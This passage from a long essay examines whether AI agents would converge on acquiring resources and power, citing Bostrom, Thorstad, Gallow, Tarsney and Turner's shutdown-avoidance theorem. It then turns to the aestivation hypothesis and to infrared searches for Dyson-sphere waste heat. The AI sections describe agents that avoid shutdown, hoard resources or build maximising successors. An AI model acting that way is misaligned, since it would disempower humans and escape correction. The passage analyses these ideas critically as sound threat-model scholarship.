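Independent checks would reduce the chance of failure as in the first row, but repeating a flawed check would stop reducing it after a certain point. If the machine's definition of a paperclip is wrong, a million more inspections using that definition will not reveal the mistake.

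### Which agents stop

The chess robot belongs in the last row of the table if each extra unit of resources wins it as many games as the one before. A machine that wants as many digits of pi as possible belongs there too. The millionth unit is worth as much to such an agent as the first, so it stops only when acquiring another unit would take more than the unit yields. Even with such a goal, a patient reversible computer might gather matter for memory rather than free energy.

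A satisficer accepts any plan that is good enough. Benson-Tilsen and Soares trace the idea to Herbert Simon in 1956. If each unit of free energy halves the chance of failure and the standard is a 99.9 per cent chance of success, ten units are enough. But a satisficer would also accept a plan that meets the standard using far more. Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out that one sure way to meet it would be to build a powerful second agent that maximises.

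Designers could also make an agent account for its side effects, for instance by subtracting a penalty for every unit of resources it takes. Even a tiny penalty works for a bounded goal, since it acts like the costs in the table. But if the goal's value grows in proportion to resources, the penalty has to exceed what a unit is worth to the agent.

An agent that discounts the future, valuing next year's results less than this year's, may still keep expanding. Distant gains are worth almost nothing to it now, but Bostrom argues that the resources used to obtain them are discounted by the same factor, so a launch that is worthwhile today will be equally worthwhile in 100 million years.

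The important factor is instead the delay between spending resources and gaining more. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, a probe that takes 42 years to reach the nearest star, at a tenth of the speed of light, must bring in about eight times the resources spent on it. The nearest large galaxy is 2.5 million light years away. Even at half the speed of light, the resources gained would have to exceed those spent by a factor of more than 10^(100,000). An agent with this discount rate might spread from star to star, but it would never set out for that galaxy.

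Some goals leave no time to gather resources. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines an agent that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Gathering resources first would delay the delivery.

### An agent that wants maximum entropy

Most agents would want free energy for what they could do with it, but an agent whose final goal was to maximize entropy would want to get rid of it. If that goal covered only one sealed room, the agent would let everything inside burn, mix and settle to one temperature, and would have no use for energy from outside.

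If the goal were to maximize the entropy of the whole universe, every star and every lump of coal would contain free energy that still had to be dissipated. Much of that would happen without the agent, so a patient agent could leave the stars to burn out. But this would not bring the universe to maximum entropy, because black holes can hold far more entropy than the matter that goes into them. The Sun has an entropy of roughly 10⁵⁸ bits, and a black hole of the same mass would have about 10⁷⁷. A black hole's entropy also grows as the square of its mass, so merging two equal black holes without losing any mass would double their total entropy.

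This agent would have reason to send out probes and pile up matter, and would use free energy to do so. From the outside, it might look much like an agent that wanted paperclips, but it would count a reserve it never used as a failure. The example supports the claim that agents with very different goals would want control over free energy, but not that they would all want to keep it.

### Useful, pursued, or pursued to catastrophe

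In his statement of instrumental convergence, Bostrom starts from the claim that certain things would raise an agent's chance of success and infers that many agents are likely to pursue them. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates these two claims and adds a third. "Goal Realization" is the claim that certain things, such as resources, would help with a wide range of goals. "Goal Pursuit" is the claim that a wide range of agents are likely to pursue them. "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit" is the claim that these agents are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

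Thorstad accepts that money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Gallow similarly says that becoming a billionaire would help him but is not worth the time and the risk of failure.

One reply is that acquiring resources would cost a superintelligent machine much less. Gallow objects that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who calls the costs low assumes something about the agent's desires. This objection holds for boredom and guilt, but less so for energy and time, because a better machine would need less of both for the same task whatever it wanted.

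Catastrophe requires more than wanting some resources. Most people want some money, but very few want to rule the world. Thorstad's third claim requires an agent that cares very little about human disempowerment, or cares so much about something else that disempowerment hardly matters to it. He doubts that small errors in training would produce such an extreme agent.

Part of Thorstad's evidence is an exchange with the language model GPT-4o. He asked it to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies, and when he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave moral reasons. This is weak evidence about resource-seeking because it shows how one model answers a question, not what an agent would do with tools and a chance to acquire resources.

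Thorstad also describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. The agent came to value the keys themselves, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. He attributes this to the system's simplicity and expects broader training to make such mistakes rarer. The result still matters for premise 3 because it shows another way hoarding can arise. The agent gathered keys that did nothing for its intended goal, so a calculation of diminishing returns would not have predicted when it would stop. The resource was an object in a game, however, rather than energy.

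### Counting goals

Premise 3 is about "nearly every goal", so its defenders need some way to count goals. One attempt is a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They describe an agent's situation as a network of states, each with a reward, and swap the rewards between states in every possible way. A move that keeps more options open is the better choice in at least as many of these arrangements as a move that keeps fewer. Shutdown is a single state with no way out, so avoiding it is better in most arrangements. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents that give future rewards nearly full weight will also tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

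Thorstad replies with a thought experiment that replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent only does harmless things such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most arrangements of rewards favour entering it. Either engineers could make agents harmless by adding a Dreamland, or a sensible agent would see that all those states are much the same, in which case the number of states would be weak evidence of what the agent will do.

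Gallow counts goals differently, by imagining an agent called Sia whose desires are drawn at random, with no bias towards any way the world could turn out. Her own actions are part of how the world turns out, so she may like or dislike acquiring resources for its own sake. Given any two options in a one-off decision, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either one. Gallow finds no general bias towards resource acquisition.

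He does find three other biases, with Sia somewhat more likely to choose options that leave less to chance, that preserve her present desires, or that give her more choices later. The first bias can be modest. In one of his illustrations, Sia has three options and chooses them with probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

The first and third biases can conflict when an agent considers a plan to gain power, because such a plan usually opens up more choices but also leaves more to chance. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, an online discussion of his draft, Gallow says he has no idea which bias would be stronger in a given decision.

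Defenders can answer that nobody builds machines with goals like Sia's. Engineers usually specify a result, such as paperclips or won games, and say little or nothing about how the machine should achieve it. *Instrumental convergence*, an article on the forum LessWrong, describes an agent that wants either paperclips or diamonds. An observer who didn't know which could still guess with some confidence that the agent would seek more matter, energy and computation.

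This is a good reply for goals that concern only a product and have no upper limit. Gallow's result does not cover them, because he lets desires be about conduct as well as outcomes. But the reply also narrows premise 3 to a claim about the goals that people are likely to give machines. Evidence about how engineers train machines would support that claim better than a count of possible goals. Gallow also calls for more careful empirical work.

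### Ranking options without knowing the goal

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the convergence claim. He defines an agent's power as the set of lotteries it can choose from, where a lottery gives the probability of each final outcome. He proves that if more energy would let an agent improve on every lottery it could otherwise choose, whichever outcomes it preferred, then an agent that maximises expected value and is not indifferent between all outcomes will want the energy and accept a small enough risk to get it. So if getting extra energy requires no sacrifice and helps with everything, premise 3 is close to a theorem.

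Real choices usually involve giving something up. Tarsney acknowledges that it is an idealisation to suppose that a general resource such as energy or money helps with every goal. He also proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict which option an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose.

His example works for three or more outcomes, and using ten makes the arithmetic easy. With the first option, the agent can rule out one outcome, leaving each of the other nine with probability 1/9. With the second, it can raise one outcome's probability to 1/4, leaving each of the others with probability 1/12. If the agent considers nine outcomes good and one bad, the first option guarantees a good outcome, while the second leaves a 1/12 chance of the bad one. If it considers only one outcome good, its chance of success is 1/9 with the first option and 1/4 with the second.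 The first option is therefore better for an agent that considers nearly all outcomes good, and the second is better for one that considers very few good.

An agent may have to choose between a stronger vault and a larger power station. An observer who knows only that both are useful cannot predict which one the agent will choose.

The problem is less serious near the top of the scale of power. An agent with absolute power could bring about any outcome with certainty, so no maximiser would prefer any other position. Nearly absolute power would be nearly as attractive. Tarsney therefore thinks that convergence predicts most about agents with a good chance of gaining such power, unless they already expect to do very well without it or would have to give up too much to pursue it. Convergence would predict much less in a world of many rivals, where seeking power is dangerous and rules out other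 things an agent may want.

The defenders' best reply combines this case with the last row of the table. The conclusion can matter without being true of nearly every agent, because a single agent with an unbounded goal, a way to expand that takes few resources and no serious rivals would have reason to keep acquiring free energy as long as it could reach any. Tarsney remarks that even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about. Thorstad's challenge still applies to this version, because its defenders would have to show that people are likely to build such an agent, which the physics of free energy cannot establish.

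## Saving free energy for a colder universe: the aestivation hypothesis

An agent with a large supply of free energy also has to decide when to use it. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit is proportional to temperature, and the universe is getting colder, so a joule saved for later might allow far more computation than one used now. Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković concluded that an advanced civilisation would gather resources early and then do almost nothing with them for over a trillion years. Their argument grew out of the older question of whether thought could continue forever on a finite supply of energy.

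### Dyson's plan for endless thought

Dyson (1979), in *Time Without End*, considered a universe that expands and cools forever. He assumed that consciousness depends on the structure of matter rather than the substance, so living things could take on forms suited to the cold. Under his scaling hypothesis, a creature rebuilt to run at half the temperature would have the same experiences at half the speed, and each thought would take half the energy. It would therefore use a quarter of the power, because power scales with the square of the temperature. A person gives off about 200 watts at 300 kelvin. A copy adapted to 3 kelvin would give off 0.02 watts and take 100 seconds to have a thought that now takes one second.

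Cooling alone is not enough, because waste heat has to leave as radiation. Dyson showed that the maximum power a radiator with a fixed number of electrons can emit falls as the cube of the temperature, whereas the rate at which a society produces heat falls only as the square. Below a certain temperature, a society would therefore produce heat faster than it could radiate it. For humanity, with the electrons in the Earth's biosphere as its radiator, that temperature is about 10⁻²¹ kelvin. A society that cannot cool any further uses energy at a constant rate and eventually runs out.

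Dyson's solution was for the society to hibernate, thinking for part of the time and sleeping for the rest while its radiator keeps working. In his example, both the temperature and the fraction of time spent awake fall in proportion to t^(−3/8), where t is the age of the universe. Total experience up to time t then grows without limit, as t^(1/4). Average power falls as t^(−9/8), fast enough for total energy use to stay finite. A society as complex as present humanity could continue forever on about as much energy as the Sun radiates in eight hours.

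Memory was a further problem, since a fixed number of atoms can hold only a limited number of digital records. Dyson proposed analogue records, such as the angle between two stars. As the stars move apart, an observer can measure the angle to more digits, so the memory's capacity grows with the logarithm of time.

### Why the plan fails

Krauss and Starkman, in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, took up the plan after astronomers had found evidence that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. Under steady acceleration, every observer has a horizon, and no signal from beyond it can ever arrive. The horizon gives off very faint thermal radiation at a constant temperature, and no society can get colder than that without running a refrigerator. Each thought then takes at least a fixed amount of energy, so a finite supply allows only a finite number of thoughts. That number could still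 be vast. At a minimum temperature of 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, eight hours of the Sun's output would power about 10⁵⁰ moments of thought for a society like ours, if waste heat were the only constraint.

Krauss and Starkman also argued that hibernation would fail in any universe that expands forever:

- Something has to wake the sleepers. An alarm clock uses energy, and sooner or later it breaks while there is nobody awake to repair it.
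- Without a horizon, a finite object receives only a finite number of photons from the cosmic background over all future time. It eventually loses thermal contact with its surroundings, so it can no longer compute reversibly.
- A society with finite memory has to erase old records to make room for new experience. It could shuffle the same data reversibly forever, but Krauss and Starkman do not count that as life.

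They put the resulting limits at more than 10⁵⁰ years, so they considered them of more philosophical than practical interest. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) cites Dyson himself as saying that his scenario does not work if the acceleration continues. It also reports his reply to Krauss and Starkman that the core of the argument survives if analogue computers replace digital ones.

### A joule that gains value with time

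Sandberg and colleagues asked how a civilisation could get the most computation from a finite supply of free energy, without requiring thought to last forever. Even a reversible computer has to erase bits when it corrects errors, and erasure takes less work when the computer can release heat into a colder bath. The coldest bath of unlimited size is the cosmic background radiation, now at about 2.7 kelvin. Its temperature falls exponentially as space expands, until it reaches a minimum of 2.67 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, set by the horizon radiation, in about 1.4 trillion years.

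One joule can erase at most 3.9 × 10²² bits today and 3.9 × 10⁵² bits once the universe reaches its minimum temperature, which is 10³⁰ times as many. On this accounting, the Earth's mass, converted to energy at the end of the wait, would allow about a hundred times as many erasures as the whole observable universe would now. A civilisation that wants computation should therefore wait. Sandberg and colleagues call this aestivation, the term for sleeping through a hot season.

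The temperature floor also gives the civilisation a reason to stop waiting. If the sky kept cooling forever, further delay would always seem worthwhile and the civilisation would never use its stored free energy.

Even after the wait, it has to work slowly, because its own waste heat warms it. A black sphere that gives off power P settles at a temperature proportional to P^(1/4), so a fixed store of energy pays for more erasures when the civilisation spends it slowly. Sandberg and colleagues work this out for a civilisation that fills a supercluster, a large group of galaxies, and uses the mass of its ordinary matter as fuel. Their powers and durations imply a store of about 2 × 10⁶² joules, which gives these totals:

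| Working temperature | Pace | Total erasures |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 kelvin (today's sky) | No waiting | 7 × 10⁸⁴ |
| 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ kelvin | Store lasts 10³³ years | 2 × 10⁹⁰ |
| 10⁻⁸ kelvin | Store lasts 6 × 10⁴⁴ years | 2 × 10⁹³ |
| About 10⁻³⁰ kelvin | 10¹⁷ years for each erasure | 2 × 10¹¹⁵ |

(For the second row the paper gives 10⁸⁰, which is fewer than the same energy could erase today and does not follow from the paper's formula.) Sandberg and colleagues describe the third row as more realistic than the last, because below about 10⁻⁸ kelvin quantum effects limit a memory more than heat does. Waiting would then yield a gain of about 300 million times, rather than 10³⁰. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel, whose criticism is discussed below, add that photons at the coldest temperatures would carry so little energy that even a minute photon mass would matter. Experiments have ruled out only masses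 about 10¹⁷ times larger than that.

### An answer to Fermi's question

The physicist Enrico Fermi asked why, if intelligent life is common, nobody has seen any sign of it. The aestivation hypothesis is that old civilisations already control much of the universe but are inactive. It rests on six assumptions:

1. Some civilisations matured much earlier than humanity.
2. They can spread over large volumes and control what is there.
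3. They can coordinate their own members.
4. They can hold their territory against other civilisations.
5. At least some mature civilisations choose to aestivate.
6. Aestivation is largely invisible.

Sandberg and colleagues consider the first two likely, and the third and fourth hard to judge. The fifth draws on premise 3, since they assume that more resources help with nearly all goals and that computation is a good measure of what resources can achieve. A civilisation that discounts the future might still wait if it counts only the time it experiences, because a trillion years of sleep would feel like an instant.

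A single civilisation, or a faction within one, could undermine the explanation by staying active and filling the sky with visible activity. Sandberg and colleagues reply that dormant civilisations would leave machines to guard their resources. These machines could, for example, stop younger civilisations from launching self-copying probes. A guarded region would then look quiet even if some of its inhabitants did not want to sleep.

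The sixth assumption is more difficult, because stars burn throughout the wait and their light escapes. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a star like the Sun loses only about 0.07 per cent of its mass as light over its lifetime, too little to justify enclosing it. Their argument is convincing only if the civilisation can turn any matter entirely into energy, which nobody knows how to do. If it could only fuse hydrogen into iron, the same light would be about 8 per cent of the star's usable energy, and a civilisation willing to sleep for a trillion years might well want to keep it.

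Other ways of conserving resources would be easy to see. A civilisation that valued dark matter would have reason to steer galaxies away from collisions, and steering them would take about 500 trillion times the Sun's power for a billion years. One that wanted as much mass as possible could pull in distant matter before cosmic expansion carried it out of reach, increasing the mass of its supercluster by up to a few thousand times. Astronomers see nothing like this. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that any aestivators nearby care little about dark matter or about keeping distant matter together. They suggest looking for subtler signs, such as galaxies that lose less gas than expected.

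### One bit for one bit

The main objection came from the physicists Charles Bennett and Jess Riedel and the economist Robin Hanson, in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019). They argue that one bit of negentropy erases one bit of error at any temperature, so a civilisation gains nothing by waiting for the universe to cool.

Hanson and Sandberg had argued about this on a mailing list in 2014. Hanson said a careful agent could use the same resource to erase the same number of bits over a wide range of temperatures. Sandberg asked how anyone could reversibly dump a bit into the cosmic background radiation. According to the 2019 comment, a civilisation should put the entropy somewhere other than the background radiation.

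Because the aestivation paper does not specify a full model, Bennett and colleagues built one, with help from its authors by email. It has four parts:

- a memory tape that gradually fills with random bits as the civilisation corrects errors;
- a store that can supply a great deal of work but cannot absorb entropy;
- an infinite bath, the sky, whose temperature falls on a fixed schedule;
- a machine that uses work from the store to move entropy from the tape into the bath.

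In this model, entropy can go only into the sky. Erasing N bits takes NkT ln 2 of work, where T is the temperature of the sky, so waiting for the sky to cool lets the same energy erase more bits, as Sandberg and colleagues say. Sandberg confirmed that the critics had summarised his argument fairly, though the critics note that this does not mean the authors endorse the model.

Bennett and colleagues object to the second item on the list because real matter can absorb entropy whenever it is out of equilibrium. Suppose a civilisation has two blocks, at 300 and 100 kelvin, each of which takes 1,000 joules to warm by one kelvin. An ideal engine between them can power the eraser, which puts the tape's entropy into the cooler block. When both blocks reach 200 kelvin and the engine stops, their combined entropy has risen by 288 joules per kelvin, so they have absorbed 3 × 10²⁵ bits. In general,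 a store can erase as many bits as it has bits of negentropy. The temperature of the sky makes no difference, because the sky plays no part.

This does not yet show that erasing early is free, since the civilisation might have got more from the same store later. A battery that holds one joule makes the comparison simple. Suppose that the sky is at 3 kelvin now and will later be at 0.3 kelvin, and that the civilisation also has a large, perfectly insulated rock at 3 kelvin. It has three options, with results in units of 10²² bits:

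| Plan | Erased now | Erased later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait, then release the heat to the sky | 0 | 34.8 | 34.8 |
| Erase now and release the heat to the sky | 3.5 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Erase now and put the heat into the rock | 3.5 | 31.3 | 34.8 |

Under the third plan, the joule is still in the rock as heat at 3 kelvin. When the sky reaches 0.3 kelvin, an engine can turn 90 per cent of that heat back into work and erase the remaining bits. Early activity reduces the total only if the heat went into the sky, where nobody can recover it. Bennett and colleagues compare that mistake to eating one's seed corn.

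The table also supports the original argument's claim that a colder sky makes a tenfold larger total possible, but a civilisation doesn't have to stay idle to benefit from it. In practice the rock would leak heat as the sky cooled, whereas an energy barrier can keep a battery charged almost indefinitely. Waiting therefore keeps some advantage if insulation is poor, and Bennett and colleagues don't analyse the ultimate limits of insulation.

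### When waiting does pay

Suppose that the civilisation has used up every difference within its territory, so that all its matter is at one temperature T_R. Only the difference between that matter and the sky is left. When the matter cools by a small amount dT_R, it gives up heat C dT_R, where C is its heat capacity. An ideal engine turns a fraction 1 − T/T_R of this into work, with T the temperature of the sky. Adding up the work until the matter is as cold as the sky, and dividing by kT ln 2, gives the number of bits it can erase:

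N = C/(k ln 2) × (R − 1 − ln R),

where R is the starting value of T_R/T. For matter at 300 kelvin, the bracket is 6.7 with the sky at 30 kelvin and 105 with the sky at 2.7. When R is large, N is nearly proportional to 1/T, as in the aestivation paper.

The civilisation now loses by acting early, because an engine needs a temperature difference and each use removes the difference. Take a block with a heat capacity of 1,000 joules per kelvin, roughly that of a kilogram of rock, while the sky cools from 30 to 2.7 kelvin:

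| Strategy | Total of the brackets | Bits erased |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for 2.7 kelvin, then erase once | 105 | 1.1 × 10²⁸ |
| Erase at 30 kelvin and again at 2.7 | 14.4 | 1.5 × 10²⁷ |
| Erase at 30 kelvin, then in ten equal-ratio steps | 7.0 | 7.3 × 10²⁶ |
| Erase at 30 kelvin, then continuously | 6.7 | 7.0 × 10²⁶ |

Bennett and colleagues call the last strategy greedy. When the sky cools by a small fraction, the number of bits gained is proportional to the square of that fraction. Halving the size of the steps doubles their number but quarters the gain from each, so the extra total shrinks towards zero. (The formula also assumes a constant heat capacity. That of real solids drops steeply near absolute zero, so the figures are only illustrative.)

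Waiting is therefore the best policy once two conditions hold: the civilisation controls all the matter it can reach and can stop it from wasting free energy, and that matter has reached internal equilibrium, apart from gravity. The present universe is far from this state. Stars at thousands of kelvin shine into space at 2.7 kelvin, and almost all the free energy they release is wasted. An advanced civilisation would have more reason to gather that free energy than to wait.

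Sandberg and colleagues themselves mention that a black hole could serve as a heat sink and make waiting unnecessary. A black hole's temperature is inversely proportional to its mass. At a billion solar masses it is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ kelvin, far colder than today's sky, and the sky will take another 520 billion years to become that cold. In principle, a joule of heat released into the hole at its own temperature could allow some 4 × 10¹⁶ times as many bit erasures as a joule released into the sky now. Erasing bits at close to that efficiency would be extremely slow, because so little heat flows at such low temperatures.

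### A reason to control inert matter

In an expanding universe, Bennett and colleagues find a use for matter that has no negentropy because it is at the same temperature as everything around it. With a little insulating material, a civilisation can build a large empty box that traps some of the background radiation. The trapped radiation is a finite reservoir that the civilisation controls. An engine can run between this cold reservoir and a warmer one, and move entropy from the memory into the trapped radiation. Because the entropy never escapes into the open sky, the step is reversible and gives up no future gain.

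The civilisation can repeat this for as long as it has material for more boxes. The cooling of the sky is therefore an additional reason to gather resources, since it makes even inert matter useful. But the gain from each box is small. The background radiation now inside a box one kilometre on each side has a heat capacity of about 6 × 10⁻⁵ joules per kelvin, the same as 0.06 milligrams of rock at room temperature. The incentive matters only to a civilisation that can build enormous boxes with very thin walls, or that has run out of better sinks.

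None of this is specific to computers. A civilisation that wanted to arrange galaxies into sculptures would lose free energy to friction instead of errors, and would face the same choices about when to act. For computers, an appendix to the journal version of Bennett and colleagues' comment points out that the aestivation paper leaves friction out and counts only error correction. A gate that takes a time τ produces an amount of entropy from friction proportional to 1/τ, while errors accumulate in proportion to τ. The total per operation is

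a/τ + bτ,

which is least when τ is √(a/b). If a gate produces one bit of entropy when it runs in a nanosecond, and errors add one bit every thousand seconds, the best time is a millisecond and the total is two millionths of a bit. Running faster or slower would use more negentropy. So even a civilisation with nothing to limit it but its stock of negentropy has a best speed, and that speed is not zero.

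In a blog post, *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active*, Hanson concludes that aliens might want to run their computers slowly but should start as soon as possible. They would also have to stay active enough to notice and respond to an attack. If he is right, old civilisations should give off some waste heat now, and the lack of visible aliens needs another explanation.

### What each unit leaves out

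Sandberg and colleagues measured resources in joules, but the number of bits a joule can erase depends on where the heat goes. They assumed it goes into the sky, so every store of energy becomes more valuable as the sky cools. They noted that a reservoir of ordered spins could allow erasure without energy, but assumed that such reservoirs would usually take work to make. That may be true of spins, but natural differences in temperature and composition are everywhere, and they can absorb entropy too.

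Counting in bits avoids this mistake, but the count still depends on what the system includes, as with the hot iron in the cooler room. A rock and a sky that are both at 3 kelvin have no negentropy. When the sky cools to 0.3 kelvin, the two together have a great deal, even though the rock has not changed, because the expansion of the universe has raised their maximum possible entropy. Bits measure what a civilisation can do with the matter it controls today, but a civilisation planning for the far future also needs to know how cold its surroundings will become.

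The two sides disagree about when to spend free energy, but they agree that a civilisation that wants as much computation as possible should spread early to acquire it, before rivals or the expansion of the universe put matter out of its reach. Neither account gives a civilisation with a modest goal any reason to spread early.

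## The Kardashev scale and the search for waste heat

Hanson expects old civilisations to spread early and use free energy as they go. If they do, they should give off heat that telescopes could detect. Astronomers have looked for this heat around millions of stars and in more than 100,000 galaxies, and have confirmed no detections. The implications for premise 3 depend on how much energy a civilisation would have to use before each search could detect it.

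### Ranking civilisations by power

In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev sorted civilisations into three types by the power they use. His Type I used about as much as humanity did then, although later writers usually mean all the power available on a planet. Type II uses the whole output of a star, and Type III the output of a galaxy. Carl Sagan later filled the gaps between the types with the formula

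K = (log₁₀ P − 6)/10,

where P is the power in watts. Each tenfold increase in power adds 0.1.

| Source or user of power | Watts | K |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's solar panels in orbit | 3 × 10⁷ | 0.14 |
| Humanity as a whole | 2 × 10¹³ | 0.73 |
| Sunlight the Earth absorbs | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 1.11 |
| The Sun | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 2.06 |
| Kardashev's Type III | 4 × 10³⁷ | 3.16 |

Reading the scale as a measure of progress assumes that civilisations capture more energy as they advance. If humanity's power use grew by 2 per cent a year, after about 440 years it would equal the power the Earth absorbs from the Sun, and after about 1,540 years it would equal the Sun's entire output. Wright (2023) gives the reasoning behind the searches in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*. Life exploits differences in free energy to reproduce, and technology can remove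 many of the limits on its growth, so its energy use might in principle rise until it takes all the light of a star. Concluding that civilisations would do this, and not only that they could, requires something like premise 3.

The scale also counts only the energy a civilisation uses, not what it owns. A civilisation would rank near the bottom if it had stored the fuel of a whole supercluster and was waiting for the universe to cool before using it.

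### Why captured starlight comes out as heat

Dyson pointed out in 1960 that a civilisation can't hide its energy use just by enclosing its star. The enclosure heats up until it radiates energy as fast as the star supplies it.

For a full shell of radius R around a star of luminosity L, the balance is

L = 4πR²σT⁴,

where σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ in standard units. The inside of the shell glows too, but the opposite wall absorbs that light, so only the outer surface loses energy. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, each square metre has to radiate 1,361 watts, which gives a temperature of 394 kelvin, or 121 °C. The shell shines brightest at a wavelength of about 7.4 micrometres, in the mid-infrared, whereas the Sun is brightest at about 0.5. The temperature falls as the square root of the distance, so a shell ten times further out would be at about 124 kelvin.

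A solid shell would be unstable. According to *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), Dyson told early critics that he meant a swarm of separate collectors in orbit. Nobody would have to plan such a swarm as a single project. Wright compares it to a growing forest that eventually closes its canopy. But he estimates that a layer one centimetre thick at the Earth's distance from the Sun would take about the mass of the Earth.

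### Shells as engines and computers

Wright asks what a shell could do with the energy as it passes through. Thermal radiation that carries a power L at temperature T also carries entropy at a rate of 4L/3T. A shell that takes in light at the star's surface temperature T_s and releases heat at T can therefore get rid of

(4L/3) × (1/T − 1/T_s)

of extra entropy each second. If that entropy all comes from erasing memory at Landauer's limit, the shell at 394 kelvin can erase about 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ bits a second.

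Some writers have imagined a "Matrioshka Brain", a set of nested shells in which each one computes with the waste heat of the shell inside it. Wright finds little or no advantage in this. With an inner shell at 1,000 kelvin and an outer one at 394, the inner shell contributes 1/1,000 − 1/T_s and the outer one 1/394 − 1/1,000. These add up to 1/394 − 1/T_s, the same as a single ideal shell at 394 kelvin.

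He also concludes that a limited amount of material is generally best used in a very small, hot shell. Moving a full shell from a quarter of the Earth's distance from the Sun to the full distance lowers its temperature from 788 to 394 kelvin. At the same thickness, the larger shell needs 16 times as much material but computes only 2.2 times as fast.

Energy can also leave as radio waves or laser light, which can carry very little entropy. In the ideal case, a shell at 394 kelvin could emit 93 per cent of the star's power this way and only 7 per cent as heat. Most other activities, including keeping a biosphere alive, eventually turn all the energy they use into heat.

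### Galaxies

The main surveys use data from WISE, a NASA space telescope that mapped the whole sky at four infrared wavelengths between 3.4 and 22 micrometres. The Glimpsing Heat from Alien Technologies project, or Ĝ, used these data to look for civilisations that span whole galaxies. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. II* (2014) set out a plan to examine about 100,000 galaxies, with the aim of detecting waste heat equal to a quarter of a galaxy's starlight.

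The survey fell short of that sensitivity. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III* (2015) reports no galaxy with more than 5.7 times as much waste heat as visible starlight. That ratio corresponds to a civilisation capturing 85 per cent of the starlight and leaving 15 per cent visible, so the survey's upper limit was 85 per cent. According to the paper, closer checks on 50 unusual galaxies should lower the limit to 50 per cent. Dust makes the search difficult because it also absorbs starlight and re-emits it in the infrared, and the survey could not distinguish this emission from waste heat.

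*WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies* (2026) uses data from about 20,000 nearby galaxies to derive limits on waste heat from Dyson swarms. For swarms between 150 and 600 kelvin, the limits correspond to 1.7 to 2.9 per cent of starlight. Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V*, point out that these percentages assume the same stellar luminosity for every galaxy, and that the method excludes galaxies whose infrared colours suggest an active black hole or a burst of star formation. A galaxy full of Dyson swarms might have similar infrared colours.

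Curtis and colleagues instead modelled the stars, gas, dust and central black hole of 129 galaxies, using brightness measurements at up to 24 wavelengths from the ultraviolet to the mid-infrared. A swarm should add as much energy to a galaxy's infrared light as it removes from the visible light. They tested the method by adding artificial swarms to the data in 1,419 trials. They could detect a swarm that captured 4 to 5 per cent of the starlight in a quiescent galaxy, one that forms few new stars, but in a star-forming spiral the swarm had to capture at least 20 per cent.

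The light from all 129 galaxies could be explained without a swarm. When the model allowed a swarm in the spiral galaxy M77, the best fit was a swarm at about 480 kelvin capturing 18 per cent of the starlight. But dust around M77's central black hole could explain the same light. The apparent signal was strongest at the centre, and with the centre removed, the result was compatible with no swarm.

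### Seven red dwarfs

Project Hephaistos, based in Uppsala, is the largest search for shells around individual nearby stars. In *Project Hephaistos* (2024), Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues started with about five million stars within 300 parsecs (980 light years) and looked for partial shells at 100 to 700 kelvin that captured at least a tenth of the starlight. About 320,000 of the stars had usable detections at both 12 and 22 micrometres, and 11,243 of those matched a model of a star with a shell. After automatic checks for young stars, dusty surroundings and weak signals, 368 remained. The team inspected the images by eye and rejected 361, mostly because light from a neighbouring object had blended with the star's.

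The other seven are M dwarfs, which are small, dim red stars. In *Project Hephaistos* (2026), Korn, Suazo and colleagues list best-fitting shells with temperatures of 100 to 275 kelvin that capture 7 to 17 per cent of each star's light. They found that the stars themselves are ordinary, and they added three weaker candidates, H, I and J, to the original A to G.

WISE's images are blurry at these wavelengths, so a dusty galaxy behind a star can look like heat from the star. Radio surveys had recorded sources close to candidates A, B and G. Sharper radio observations identified the one near G as an active black hole in a background galaxy, more than five arcseconds from the star. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (Ren, Garrett and colleagues, 2026) then compared each star's exact position with the centre of its infrared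 emission and searched older images for faint neighbours. It found strong evidence of a background source for B and C, suggestive evidence for A, and ambiguous evidence for E, F, H and J. Candidates D and I showed no clear sign of one.

The James Webb Space Telescope has since settled the cases of D and E. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, found a galaxy about one arcsecond from D and another equally close to E. At 10 micrometres, D and E supply only about 10 and 20 per cent, respectively, of the light that WISE had blended together. A shell would have been less than a hundredth of an arcsecond across, so it would have looked like part of the star. D had passed the archival tests despite its neighbouring galaxy, so the lack of a visible neighbour near I is weak evidence for a shell there.

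Zackrisson and colleagues also explain why the 2024 paper underestimated such coincidences. It put the chance of a suitable galaxy lying behind any given star at about 1.2 in 100,000, and applied this to some 200,000 stars with detections at both wavelengths, which gives two or three cases. But a background galaxy can cause those detections, so the rate should be applied to all five million stars, which gives 60. This is an overestimate, because other checks would have removed some of these galaxies, but it makes seven coincidences unsurprising.

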